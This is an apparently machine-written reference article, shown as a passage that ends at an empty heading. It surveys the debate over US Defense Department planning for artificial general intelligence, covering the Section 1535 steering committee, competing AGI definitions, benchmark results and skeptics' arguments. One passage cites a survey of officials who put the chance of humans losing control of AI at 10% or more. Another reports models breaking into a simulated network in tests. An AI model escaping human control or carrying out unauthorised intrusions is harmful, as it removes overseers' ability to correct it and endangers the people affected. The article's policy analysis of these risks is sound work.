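# Skeptics of defense planning for artificial general intelligence before 2030

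## What defense agencies have been told to plan for, and who objects

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. In December 2025 Congress ordered the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War) to study AGI and prepare for it through a panel of senior officials, the AI Futures Steering Committee. The panel's report is due by January 31, 2027.

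Critics object to such planning for different reasons. Some think AGI is too distant or too vague to plan for. Others would rather put the effort into AI that armed forces already have, and others fear that preparing for AGI will feed an arms race with China. They disagree with one another, and several do not oppose planning itself. Much of the dispute is about what "AGI" and "planning" mean.

### What counts as AGI

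Congress left AGI undefined. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that an earlier version of the same bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy each year, defined AGI as AI with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence" on most mental tasks. DefenseScoop's report on the bill, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, used a stricter definition from IBM, under which AGI can equal people "across any task". In June 2026, Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina proposed another definition in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026). It required "human expert performance across a wide variety of domains", including cyber offense, biological and nuclear applications, persuasion and self-improvement.

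Under the phrase "any task", a single weakness is enough to keep a system from being AGI, so a skeptic can always reply that AGI has not arrived. The word "potential" loosens the definition, since a system might qualify before it has done any of the things in question. Harrigan's wording sets a higher standard of performance, that of experts, but applies it to a list of abilities that a defense ministry has particular reason to fear. A system that outdid every specialist at breaking into networks and designing pathogens but did ordinary office work badly could never be AGI by IBM's definition. It might come close by Harrigan's, and a planner could run tests to find out how close. His amendment would also have the Pentagon keep its own definitions of several tiers of AGI, which seems more useful to a planner than a single threshold.

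In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" in official documents and job titles. Researchers generally reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best human ability in nearly every domain. On November 13 the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The new name marks no technical milestone and changes no existing regulation, Vincent (2026) explains in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. Some experts find it more aspirational than accurate, Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

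### How AGI got into defense law

In January 2017 JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the US government, recommended that the Pentagon invest only modestly in AGI research. It reported that recent progress in AI had come from systems built for narrow tasks, and described AGI research as a small field with more publicity than success. JASON was judging the AI of 2016, before large language models. It was also advising on what research to fund, which is a narrower question than the one Congress later asked. A department that declines to fund AGI research may still want a plan in case somebody else builds it.

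By November 2024 some official advice had gone to the other extreme. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to monitor the security effects of economic ties with China, recommended that Congress fund a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to race to and acquire AGI. The commission used "AGI" to mean AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task.

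Senator Mike Rounds (2025) asked for much less in *S. 2604*. His bill of July 31, 2025 would have required the Secretary of Defense to set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" by April 1, 2026. The final act kept the committee and the deadline but removed AGI from the committee's name. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that helped shape the provision, writes in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that the final text drew on one section of the Senate's defense bill and one of the House's.

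### The committee and its record

The provision became law on December 18, 2025, as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Deputy Secretary of Defense co-chair the committee. The other members include the second-ranking officer of each service and of the National Guard Bureau, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, and the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget. The Under Secretary for Policy, whose office helps write the guidance for contingency plans, is not listed, though the Secretary of Defense may add members.

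Congress gave these officials six tasks:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any now existing, and for limiting its risks, up to and including AGI;
- forecast, over several time horizons, how current models, AI agents, new chips and other technologies could lead to AGI;
- assess where adversaries are heading with AI, including any attempt of theirs to build AGI;
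- work out how advanced AI inside military networks would affect future commanders;
- draw up a strategy for adopting it, with estimates of money and staff, ways for people to override the AI, and guardrails that keep human decision-making in place "to the extent practical";
- analyze the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and develop ways to counter it.

The committee must meet at least every three months and publish the unclassified part of its report. It dissolves on December 31, 2027.

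Little of this depends on AGI arriving or on an agreed definition of it, because the remit begins with the next system better than today's. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarizes the section without using the term AGI. Congress did not tell the Pentagon to build AGI, adopt a date for its arrival, or rearrange its forces in expectation of it.

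It is not clear whether the committee exists. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by June 30, 2026 that the Pentagon had met the April deadline or that the members had held a meeting, and no announcement appears to have followed by early December. The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that nothing has happened, because Congress did not require the Pentagon to report either event. Supporters have more reason to worry about the committee's resources, since Congress provided no dedicated staff or budget and the members might meet only three or four times before the report is due. Basumallik and colleagues think busy members may hand the work to less powerful subordinates, who would write something that satisfies Congress and put off the hard disagreements. They still think the committee could be worth having, because it might prompt planning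 that the department would otherwise neglect.

At least one senator, Jim Banks of Indiana, has tried to keep up the pressure. In a letter dated March 3, 2026, he asked for a staff briefing within 60 days (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). He suggested that the committee consider how well the Pentagon can predict what Chinese models will do before their release, whether AI that speeds up AI research could give one country a lasting lead, and whether the United States could detect a secret data center. These are questions for intelligence analysts, and they are worth answering whether AGI is three years away or thirty.

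The committee's work will be hard for outsiders to follow. Vincent reports that the Super Intelligence Office's website has listed only two of its leaders since the renaming. The White House also has a separate "Super Intelligence Force", whose four leaders Trump named in the autumn. According to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, it has no statutory authority, and it is not the panel that Congress ordered.

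The defense bill for fiscal 2027 looks set to add little about AGI, at least on the Senate side. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) tracks two versions, H.R. 8800 and S. 4784. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed its own. No final text had appeared by early December. The AI section of the Senate committee's summary of its bill covers the wide use of AI agents, security standards for them and a review process for autonomous weapons, but does not mention AGI.

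Individual proposals went further. With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) lists two from March, one to cover progress toward AGI in the Pentagon's annual report on China's military and one to make threats from AGI part of the job of the Pentagon's AI chief. Harrigan's amendment would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to run wargames and write crisis plans. Representative Valerie Foushee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* calls for a review of catastrophic risks from the Pentagon's own use of advanced AI. Members file hundreds of such amendments, and filing one shows only what its sponsor wants.

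### The case for planning

The planners' best argument is that AGI may arrive with little warning. In the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, holds that AGI could overturn many of the assumptions behind military plans at once. A nuclear program needs enrichment plants and leaves traces of radiation, whereas AGI needs computing power, electricity and expertise, which dozens of sites around the world already have, so a government that waits for proof may get very little notice. Beall therefore wants early-warning signs for foreign AGI programs, classified tests of new models, and plans for raids, missile strikes or assassinations aimed at AI laboratories and their staff. Sean Lavelle, a Navy engineering officer, argues in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that once intelligence is abundant, test ranges, laboratories, satellite links and factories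 that can switch designs will be scarce, and that a military that starts on them only after AGI arrives will lose time to a rival that started earlier. Accepting this reasoning doesn't require believing that AGI will arrive by 2030, only that there is a real chance it will and that being caught unprepared would be much worse than preparing unnecessarily. Banks made the same argument in his letter, saying that progress may be fast or slow and that it is wise to prepare for both.

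Some of the people who would prepare for AGI are also worried. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of the respondents had served in the Defense Department. This result measures concern and does not give a date for AGI.

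A modest chance of AGI easily justifies a few meetings and a report, but the argument gets weaker as the preparations get more expensive. Beall also wants Manhattan Project-scale funding for research on making AI do what people intend, and he wants the government to prepare the option of nationalizing AI development. Those proposals need a much stronger justification than the mere possibility of AGI.

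### Four kinds of planning and three objections

"Planning for AGI" can mean at least four activities, which differ greatly in cost and in how easily a government can reverse them.

One form of planning is to study AGI through forecasts, intelligence work and tests of models. Nearly everything in Section 1535 is either study or policy-writing that follows from it, and this mainly takes up senior people's time.

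Contingency planning means working out in advance what to do if an event happens, without assuming that it will. Militaries routinely do this for wars they do not expect to fight. Beall's plans for attacks on laboratories and Harrigan's wargames are both examples of contingency planning.

Reorganizing forces around AGI is a much bigger commitment. Lavelle would move money from maintaining existing equipment to producing cheaper weapons with shorter lives, on the theory that designs will soon go out of date quickly. If they don't, the military has worn out its old equipment for nothing. (His test ranges and satellite links are a safer purchase, since they would be useful anyway.)

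The last activity is racing to build AGI, as the commission proposed in 2024. One can support the other three without supporting this one. Beall wants the United States to beat China commercially and militarily, yet he says the AGI race "cannot be won with China—only survived", and he calls for a treaty. The Department of War (2026) also used the word "race" in the AI strategy it issued in January, but it meant getting AI into military use faster than adversaries do.

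People often group these activities together, and legislation can too. Harrigan's amendment includes study and wargames, along with updates to campaign plans and global force allocation plans, and an assessment of whether the Pentagon should run its own AGI project. Someone could reasonably support the study and wargames but oppose the rest.

The objections apply to different activities. The objection that planning is premature, because forecasts of AGI's arrival disagree and the term is vague, applies mainly to reorganizing forces and making detailed contingency plans. Much of its reasoning comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AGI is not a recognizable milestone, though they are writing about AI policy in general. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that planning is misdirected, as does Plummer in a version that leaves more to future evidence.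 This objection applies to racing to build AGI and to reorganizing forces, because both compete with present-day AI for money and attention. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson argue that planning feeds an arms race. Their objection applies to the race to build AGI, and to contingency planning only where a rival could mistake the preparations for an attempt to build it first.

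## The argument that AGI is too distant or too vague to plan around

Someone who calls AGI planning premature may mean that nobody could tell when AGI had arrived, that today's methods will not produce it soon, or that armed forces would need decades to absorb it. These claims are independent. For example, a person who expects dramatic advances in AI next year can still think the term "AGI" is useless in a war plan. The events of 2026 have weakened predictions of slow technical progress much more than they have weakened the objection to the term.

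### No visible threshold

In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in AI Snake Oil, Kapoor and Narayanan argue against the term "AGI" by contrasting AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb's explosion left its builders in no doubt that they had succeeded, and the bomb changed world politics almost at once. AGI, they argue, will have neither property. No single level of ability matters much more than the levels just above and below it, and the effects will depend on what people build around the system and how much freedom they give it. A company's announcement that it had AGI would therefore give policymakers nothing to act on.

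Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the usual definitions of AGI don't help people identify it, and that they could do so only in retrospect, once its effects were plain. OpenAI's 2018 definition refers to systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. No laboratory test can establish that, because it depends partly on what society lets the system do. However able an AI is, it cannot do a medical researcher's job if nobody allows it to run experiments on patients. Other definitions require humanlike understanding, which nobody knows how to observe. Most rely on test scores, which developers can raise without making a system more useful. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, some prominent commentators called it AGI while others saw a marginal improvement.

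This is a good objection to any plan that begins "when a rival achieves AGI", because officers would not know when to act on it. It is a weaker objection to planning in general. Navies prepare for a rival fleet that grows stronger every year by counting its ships and missiles, even though it does not become dangerous on any particular day. Planners can likewise watch for specific abilities in AI, and most of Section 1535 could stay the same if it referred to those abilities instead of AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan even suggest watching for AI that improves itself at ever greater speed. They doubt this will happen, but they admit that they could be wrong and want early-warning systems for it. They add that it could happen long before AGI or long after it.

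The lack of a threshold also doesn't mean that there is plenty of time. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to start improving itself rapidly within two to ten years, though its forecast contains no sudden jump. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* compares this progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep for anyone to want to ski down.

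### Whether today's methods can get there

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued that AGI could arrive by 2027 and would decide which country dominated the world. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, replied that this forecast assumed several unsolved problems would be solved. He thought that language models matched patterns and could not reason about anything new. On ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles that involve no language, the best model then scored 43%, against an average of 84% for people. GPT-4 got at most a tenth of its sums right once the numbers reached five digits. Models also "hallucinated", or made things up, so an AI system doing research that built each experiment on the last would soon be relying on results it had made up. Developers might also run out of good public training data around 2028, and much human expertise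 has never been written down.

The evidence about reasoning is now out of date. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scores 98.5% on the version of ARC that Kannegieter cited and 95.8% on a harder successor, according to the *Results* table kept by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzles. The foundation's third test, ARC-AGI-3, puts the player in an unfamiliar game without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. In March 2026 Chollet (2026), who devised the series, reported that people could solve every game and that the leading AI systems scored below 1%. By November 17 GPT-6.2 had scored 100%.

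That last figure depends on the test setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while an alternative preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 62.7% with notes alone and 99.9% with its reasoning preserved. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best standard score by early December was 81.2%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The standard setup allows fairer comparisons between models, but a planner worried about a rival should look at the score with reasoning preserved, because the rival will use whatever setup works.

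ARC Prize had also expected AI to keep needing more moves than people, even in games it could solve. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. The foundation still does not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often has neither. It plans a fourth test, about inventing new ideas, for early 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor have compared AI progress to climbing a mountain where each apparent summit turns out to be false, and the ARC series has followed that pattern. Astra's scores therefore undo Kannegieter's evidence but make the complaint about thresholds look stronger.

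Kannegieter had also argued that if models were as clever as their admirers thought, they would already be doing much more of people's work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), tests this more directly than puzzles do. It measures how often an AI agent completes real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about sixteen times as high. The model still falls short on most of the projects, and because freelance projects have a set brief and a defined end product, they are a poor guide to running a headquarters.

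The objection that language models hallucinate has held up better. In an onstage interview in December 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that these models are not AGI because they lack models of how the world works and hallucinate even when users tell them not to (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*). He thinks such faults are built into the technology. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures part of this problem. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, it calculates the share in which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In its results from October and November 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

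Marcus is right that the problem persists and that the most capable models can have it badly. But the large differences in rates between leading models suggest that a good deal depends on how developers build and train them, so developers can probably reduce the problem. A low rate does not make a model safe to trust with a target list, since the measure leaves out how many questions the model gets wrong in the first place. However, a model with a low rate more often admits when it does not know, which is very useful to an intelligence analyst.

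Marcus's point about world models has held up less well. While playing the ARC games, Astra wrote down the rules it had discovered in a compact notation of its own. In a separate trial that let it run code, it wrote a program to predict the movements of patrolling guards and checked the predictions against what happened. Both are world models, though of very small worlds. A defender of Marcus could answer that a system that writes its own software is no longer just a language model. That may be true, and it matters when deciding which research to fund, but it matters much less to a planner, who has to deal with the whole system.

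Neither Kannegieter nor Marcus argues against preparing. Kannegieter worried that a false deadline would lead governments to desperate measures, such as nationalizing laboratories or shutting out foreign researchers. He wrote that an extra decade would give people time to prepare better and was no reason to stop caring. Marcus said that language models give people a chance to think about what a world with AGI would be like, which is roughly what Congress has asked the Pentagon to do.

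### Judgment, commitment and the forecasters

In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Jon Lindsay, a scholar of cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". He gives the same figure for all three years because he doesn't think more time or computing power would remove the obstacle.

Lindsay takes the obstacle from the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn". Lindsay argues that today's language models still cannot make moral or institutional commitments, and that war is fought by people resolved to kill and die. Officers often describe decisions in war as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Sensors can observe, automated weapons can act, and AI can fill in missing information by prediction. But judgment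 about goals and values guides the whole loop, and Lindsay thinks this is as much a human function now as it was in the Bronze Age.

Part of Lindsay's near-zero figure comes from his definition of AGI as one system that exceeds people in all areas, which is at least as demanding as IBM's "any task". The rest comes from a philosophical claim that no benchmark can settle. If a model got full marks on every test of military judgment, Lindsay could still argue that it did not care how the war turned out, since the tests do not measure caring.

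But the same reply makes his argument less useful to a defense planner. A system can break into the controls of a power grid without caring about the grid or anything else, as long as the person who sent it does. Lindsay gives a good reason not to reorganize a force on the assumption that machines will take over a commander's judgment, but very little reassurance about what they could do for an enemy commander. He does not claim that military AI is unimportant, and he wants more attention paid to ordinary failures, such as officers who trust the software too much or start long wars because they relied on it.

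The people building AI give different forecasts for AGI. On November 25, 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at a provisional 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg's window closes on December 31, 2027, the day the AI Futures Steering Committee dissolves. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, expects AGI within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed testing for this by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity.

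These forecasts contradict Lindsay less than they appear to, because "Minimal AGI" is a much lower bar than a machine that beats everyone at everything. Lindsay would add that AI companies and defense contractors profit from such talk. They do, which is a reason to discount the forecasts but not evidence that they are wrong. A planner does not need to accept Legg's 65%, because even a modest chance justifies the cheaper kinds of planning. A skeptic who opposes those has to defend a probability close to Lindsay's zero. That is very hard to do for abilities, whatever one thinks about commitment, after a year in which ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from below 1% to 100%.

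### How quickly armed forces change

Even if AGI arrived next year, Narayanan and Kapoor would expect its economic and social effects to take decades. They explain why in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They distinguish invention, the development of new AI methods such as language models, from innovation, which turns those methods into products, and diffusion, which spreads the products through society. Diffusion may require firms to reorganize and legislators to change the law. Each stage has its own speed limit, so rapid invention does not produce equally rapid useful change.

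The essay's main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, the gains barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners who only switched to electric power saw little benefit. The large gains came once they had redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. The essay also cites a modern hospital tool for predicting sepsis, which looked accurate in its developer's tests but then missed two-thirds of cases. One of the signals it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which pointed to the diagnosis in testing but was no help with patients nobody had yet diagnosed.

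It is tempting to apply this directly to the Pentagon, which is hardly famous for quick reorganization. But Narayanan and Kapoor decline to. When they turn to arms races, they "explicitly exclude military AI", on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and has dynamics of its own. Anyone who cites the essay against defense planning is therefore extending it to a case that its authors set aside, and has to supply the missing argument. (They do discuss rivalry between countries in their essay on milestones, where they argue that the advantage will go to the country that puts AI to use most effectively, whoever builds AGI first.)

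In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, Scott Sullivan (2026), a law professor at West Point, argues that the case for slow AI adoption does not extend to the armed forces, because the constraints that slow civilian adoption are weak or missing there. A hospital hesitates because it may get sued and its existing methods work, whereas waiting looks dangerous to a military because a rival may move first. Taxpayers pay for failed weapons projects, and people near the target are harmed when a targeting system errs. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding the errors that courts and customers would expose in civilian life.

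Sullivan gives several examples. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four competing AI companies. Under its AI strategy, officials are to review the funding of exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI. With AI tools, Israeli forces went from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. A Ukrainian program invites foreign arms companies to test their products at the front. In February 2026, less than a day after the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a national security risk, the US military reportedly used the company's model, Claude, as it began operations in Iran.

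This is strong evidence that armed forces adopt AI quickly, but much weaker evidence that they benefit from it quickly, which is the point of the electric factory story. A hundred targets a day is a measure of output, and Sullivan says that outsiders cannot tell how accurate the Israeli systems are. A military could buy AI quickly and still take twenty years to learn how to fight with it. The skeptics could therefore still be right that militaries will be slow to benefit from AI, but a force that adopts AI faster than it learns to use it can do a lot of damage in the meantime.

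The AI Futures Project replies instead that the pace depends on the boldest adopters and hardly at all on the most cautious. Hospitals may have rejected the sepsis tool, but the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. It is most concerned with governments, armed forces and, above all, the AI laboratories themselves, which can use a new model the day it works. If the model speeds up their research enough, much more powerful systems will follow before the rest of society has finished adopting the old ones.

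Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI already does much of the work in AI research and that other bottlenecks remain, such as the cost of computing and the need to gather data from the real world. The two camps mainly disagree on this point, and neither the ARC scores nor the Remote Labor Index is direct evidence on it. Even if AI advanced very rapidly in the laboratory, most military uses would still require factories, training and new doctrine. Cyberattack is the most likely exception, since it needs little beyond software and computers. In tests that the UK AI Security Institute reported on December 1, 2026, OpenAI's newest models broke into a hardened simulated network without help.

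### Predicting wars and elections

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple software. They reason that chess rewards speed and calculation, where people are weak, but political events depend so much on chance that good forecasters are already nearly as accurate as anyone could be. If they are right, intelligence agencies need not fear that a rival's AI will give its leaders a decisive advantage in forecasting, which removes one of the more alarming reasons to prepare for AGI.

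The AI Futures Project accepts that chance limits how accurate forecasts can be, but sees no reason why today's best forecasters should already be at that limit. The best forecasters have improved considerably since the 1980s, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to measure their accuracy. Tetlock found a small group of "superforecasters" who beat the previous best, and later methods of combining many people's forecasts did better still. An observer in 1980 might have thought that no one could forecast better than professional pundits. The project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example, with less room for improvement than most fields.

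High scores on ARC don't refute the prediction because, unlike elections, its games involve no chance. A fair test would have models and trained teams answer the same questions before the outcomes were known, and include enough of them to separate skill from luck. It would also need an agreed definition of "meaningfully". Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they haven't decided how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration (giving odds that are consistently too high or too low). If a model won only because it was better calibrated, both sides might claim to have been right, though an intelligence agency would probably still want that model.

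## The argument that attention should go to present AI until evidence changes

Someone can think AGI is possible, or even likely, and still object to the time and money that governments spend on it. Armed forces already have AI that they don't know how to use well. On this view, they should learn to use it and wait to make larger changes until there is evidence that more advanced AI works in war.

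### Adoption before AGI

In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, an essay for Foreign Affairs, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) object to treating AGI as a race with a finish line. Politicians have come to believe that the first country to build AGI will gain an insurmountable lead, yet researchers can't agree on where that finish line is. Horowitz and Kahn expect AI to advance in steps and to reward whoever uses it best. A German engineer invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but Ford, an American company, was the first to dominate the car market because it had better ways of making cars. China is also investing in AGI, but it focuses mainly on getting existing AI into industry quickly.

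They therefore want the US government to train its employees to use AI and to warn them about automation bias, the tendency to overestimate how accurate a machine is. They also want better computing and data systems, which would probably cost billions of dollars, especially at the Pentagon.

Horowitz and Kahn object to pursuing AGI at the expense of adoption, but they say outright that they are not asking officials to stop thinking about it. Some of the policies they favor, such as research funding and a stronger power supply, would bring more advanced AI sooner. They cite Senator Rounds's bill for a steering committee as a sign of Washington's preoccupation with AGI, but the committee would study AGI rather than pursue it. In July 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a commentary that was harsher about the term itself, calling it arbitrary and praising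 the White House's AI Action Plan for leaving AGI out.

Horowitz and Kahn wrote that the best models still reasoned shallowly and performed poorly on anything new, which is hard to maintain after the ARC results of 2026. But the case for adoption doesn't depend on the models being weak, because a force that doesn't know how to use them loses more as they improve.

### Armies that reorganized too early

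In *The Case for Caution* (2025), published in War on the Rocks four days after the defense act became law, former Army officer and Pentagon official Morgan Plummer gives the military history behind this position. He recounts that in the 1950s the US Army decided tactical nuclear weapons would define the next war. It replaced its regiments with "Pentomic" formations of five battle groups, which could spread out to survive a nuclear attack. The groups proved too small to fight for long, and their command posts were too scattered to direct them. The experiment took nearly a decade and left the Army less ready for the wars it might actually have to fight. In the early 2000s, the Army began redesigning itself again, around automated and unmanned formations, under a program called Future Combat Systems. The technology did not mature, and the program's cancellation cost tens of billions of dollars.

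These plans failed for different reasons. Future Combat Systems depended on machines that never worked well enough, which honest testing could have exposed. Tactical nuclear weapons existed, but they were politically unusable and did not have the battlefield effects the Army had assumed. A laboratory test of the bombs would still have supported the Army's plan. High test scores for AI are likewise a poor reason to redesign a force without evidence that commanders can and will use the AI in combat.

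Plummer sets demanding conditions for reorganizing the military around AI. Leaders should be extraordinarily confident that AI can transform war and will soon be reliable under wartime conditions. It should also be so decisive in combat that leaving the force as it is would amount to "strategic malpractice", and the troops who use it should have shown that they trust it. He doesn't think AI is close to meeting these conditions. In one test, marines hiding in a cardboard box crept up on an autonomous weapon without its sensors detecting them.

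Plummer's cases are nearly all failures, which makes early reorganization look worse than a fuller history might. It is also hard to show that a technology is decisive in combat before a war, and the first demonstration could come from the enemy. Plummer's partial answer is to let units experiment with new AI in the field and work out what they would have to change. The US Navy did much the same with aircraft carriers between the world wars, long before it gave up on the battleship. He would also have Congress pay to replace obsolete computer systems, and he would bar any AI from helping to choose or strike targets until an independent team had tried to break it.

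None of this is an attack on Section 1535. Plummer never mentions the section or AGI, and his employer, Americans for Responsible Innovation, counted the steering committee among its policy wins.

### What AGI planning costs

The AI Futures Steering Committee costs very little because it has no budget or staff of its own. By comparison, the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four AI companies were worth up to $800 million in total. According to Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, the Army has also given the software company Salesforce a ten-year, $5.6 billion contract for AI-enabled systems, an average of $560 million a year. Giving the committee twenty staff at $250,000 each would cost the Pentagon $5 million a year, less than 1% of the Salesforce contract's annual average.

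Money may be the wrong measure, since a deputy secretary's attention is scarcer. If AGI were taking up that attention, work on present AI should be suffering, and it is. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Congress had also authorized a testing sandbox, a team to evaluate AI models and a subcommittee to oversee AI, but by August the deadlines for all three had passed and none existed.

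Kane and Chaudhry blame these problems on a policy of waiving rules to speed up adoption without building the capacity to test what the Pentagon adopts, not on AGI planning. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the main operational testing office roughly in half, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. The unit responsible for AI assurance lost people to a buyout program and a return-to-office order. In August 2025, Horowitz and Radha Iyengar Plumb had identified another cause in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. They warned that moving the Pentagon's AI leadership into its research office would add bureaucracy and signal to the military that AI was not ready for use.

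The AI Futures committee also appears to have missed its deadline. If AGI had crowded out present AI, one would expect the committee to be busy while the testing bodies were neglected, but they all look neglected. There is therefore little support for the claim that Section 1535 diverts attention from present AI. The claim is much more plausible for a Manhattan Project for AGI, which would need the same engineers and chips.

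Kane and Chaudhry's work also suggests that the Pentagon's problem with present AI is checking its accuracy rather than adopting it too slowly. In the campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Claude, through the targeting system Maven, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but the Pentagon lacks a way of knowing how many of them were right. In tests from 2024, the latest with public results, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts.

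Better testing is the clearest no-regret measure, worth taking whether or not AGI comes soon. The same laboratory could test whether Maven can recognize a tank and whether a new model can take over a network. People with quite different views of AI want better testing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025), which warns against both overestimating and underestimating military AI, recommends that the Pentagon build its own capacity to evaluate vendors' claims. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts that declines to give a date because such precision "would be misleading", also makes recommendations on evaluation infrastructure.

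### Planning without probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* offers the most developed advice on how to act before anyone knows how AI will turn out. It asks governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in its own right. Officials could fund research into how criminals and hostile states actually use AI, require reports of failures, and tell researchers what kinds of evidence would be useful. Meanwhile, the paper advises governments to be ready to change course and to prefer robust policies, which still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Its examples include early-warning systems, more technical expertise in government, and AI tools for the people who defend computer networks.

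These skeptics reject the common alternative of multiplying the harm from a catastrophe by its probability, so that a 10% chance of a disaster counts as a tenth of the disaster. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck. There is no comparable record or precise model for an AI catastrophe, so estimates of its probability are personal judgments, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

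The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor apply this standard inconsistently, since they worry that AI will erode social trust, and nobody has a precise model of that either. The reply is fair, but Narayanan and Kapoor's point still counts against a very expensive program justified only by someone's estimate of a 10% chance. It is a weak objection to contingency planning, which doesn't depend on calculating the odds.

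In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan defended their approach against the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary government powers. In their reply, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they contrast keeping powerful AI out of dangerous hands with resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They argue that restrictions depend on a single chokepoint, and that hostile states can match the best models within months. Resilience spreads the defenses out. Companies responded to worms on the early internet by fixing flaws faster, testing software automatically and paying people to report weaknesses, without anyone rationing computers.

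Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker does not have to wait for the slow organizational changes that delay AI's economic effects, so the slow diffusion they predict would not protect against attacks. They also concede that the US government has been poor at building resilience, which requires Congress to find money and agencies to cooperate. This is a problem for any policy of waiting for evidence, because a government that is slow to take routine precautions will probably also be slow to respond to a warning.

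### What a usable trigger needs

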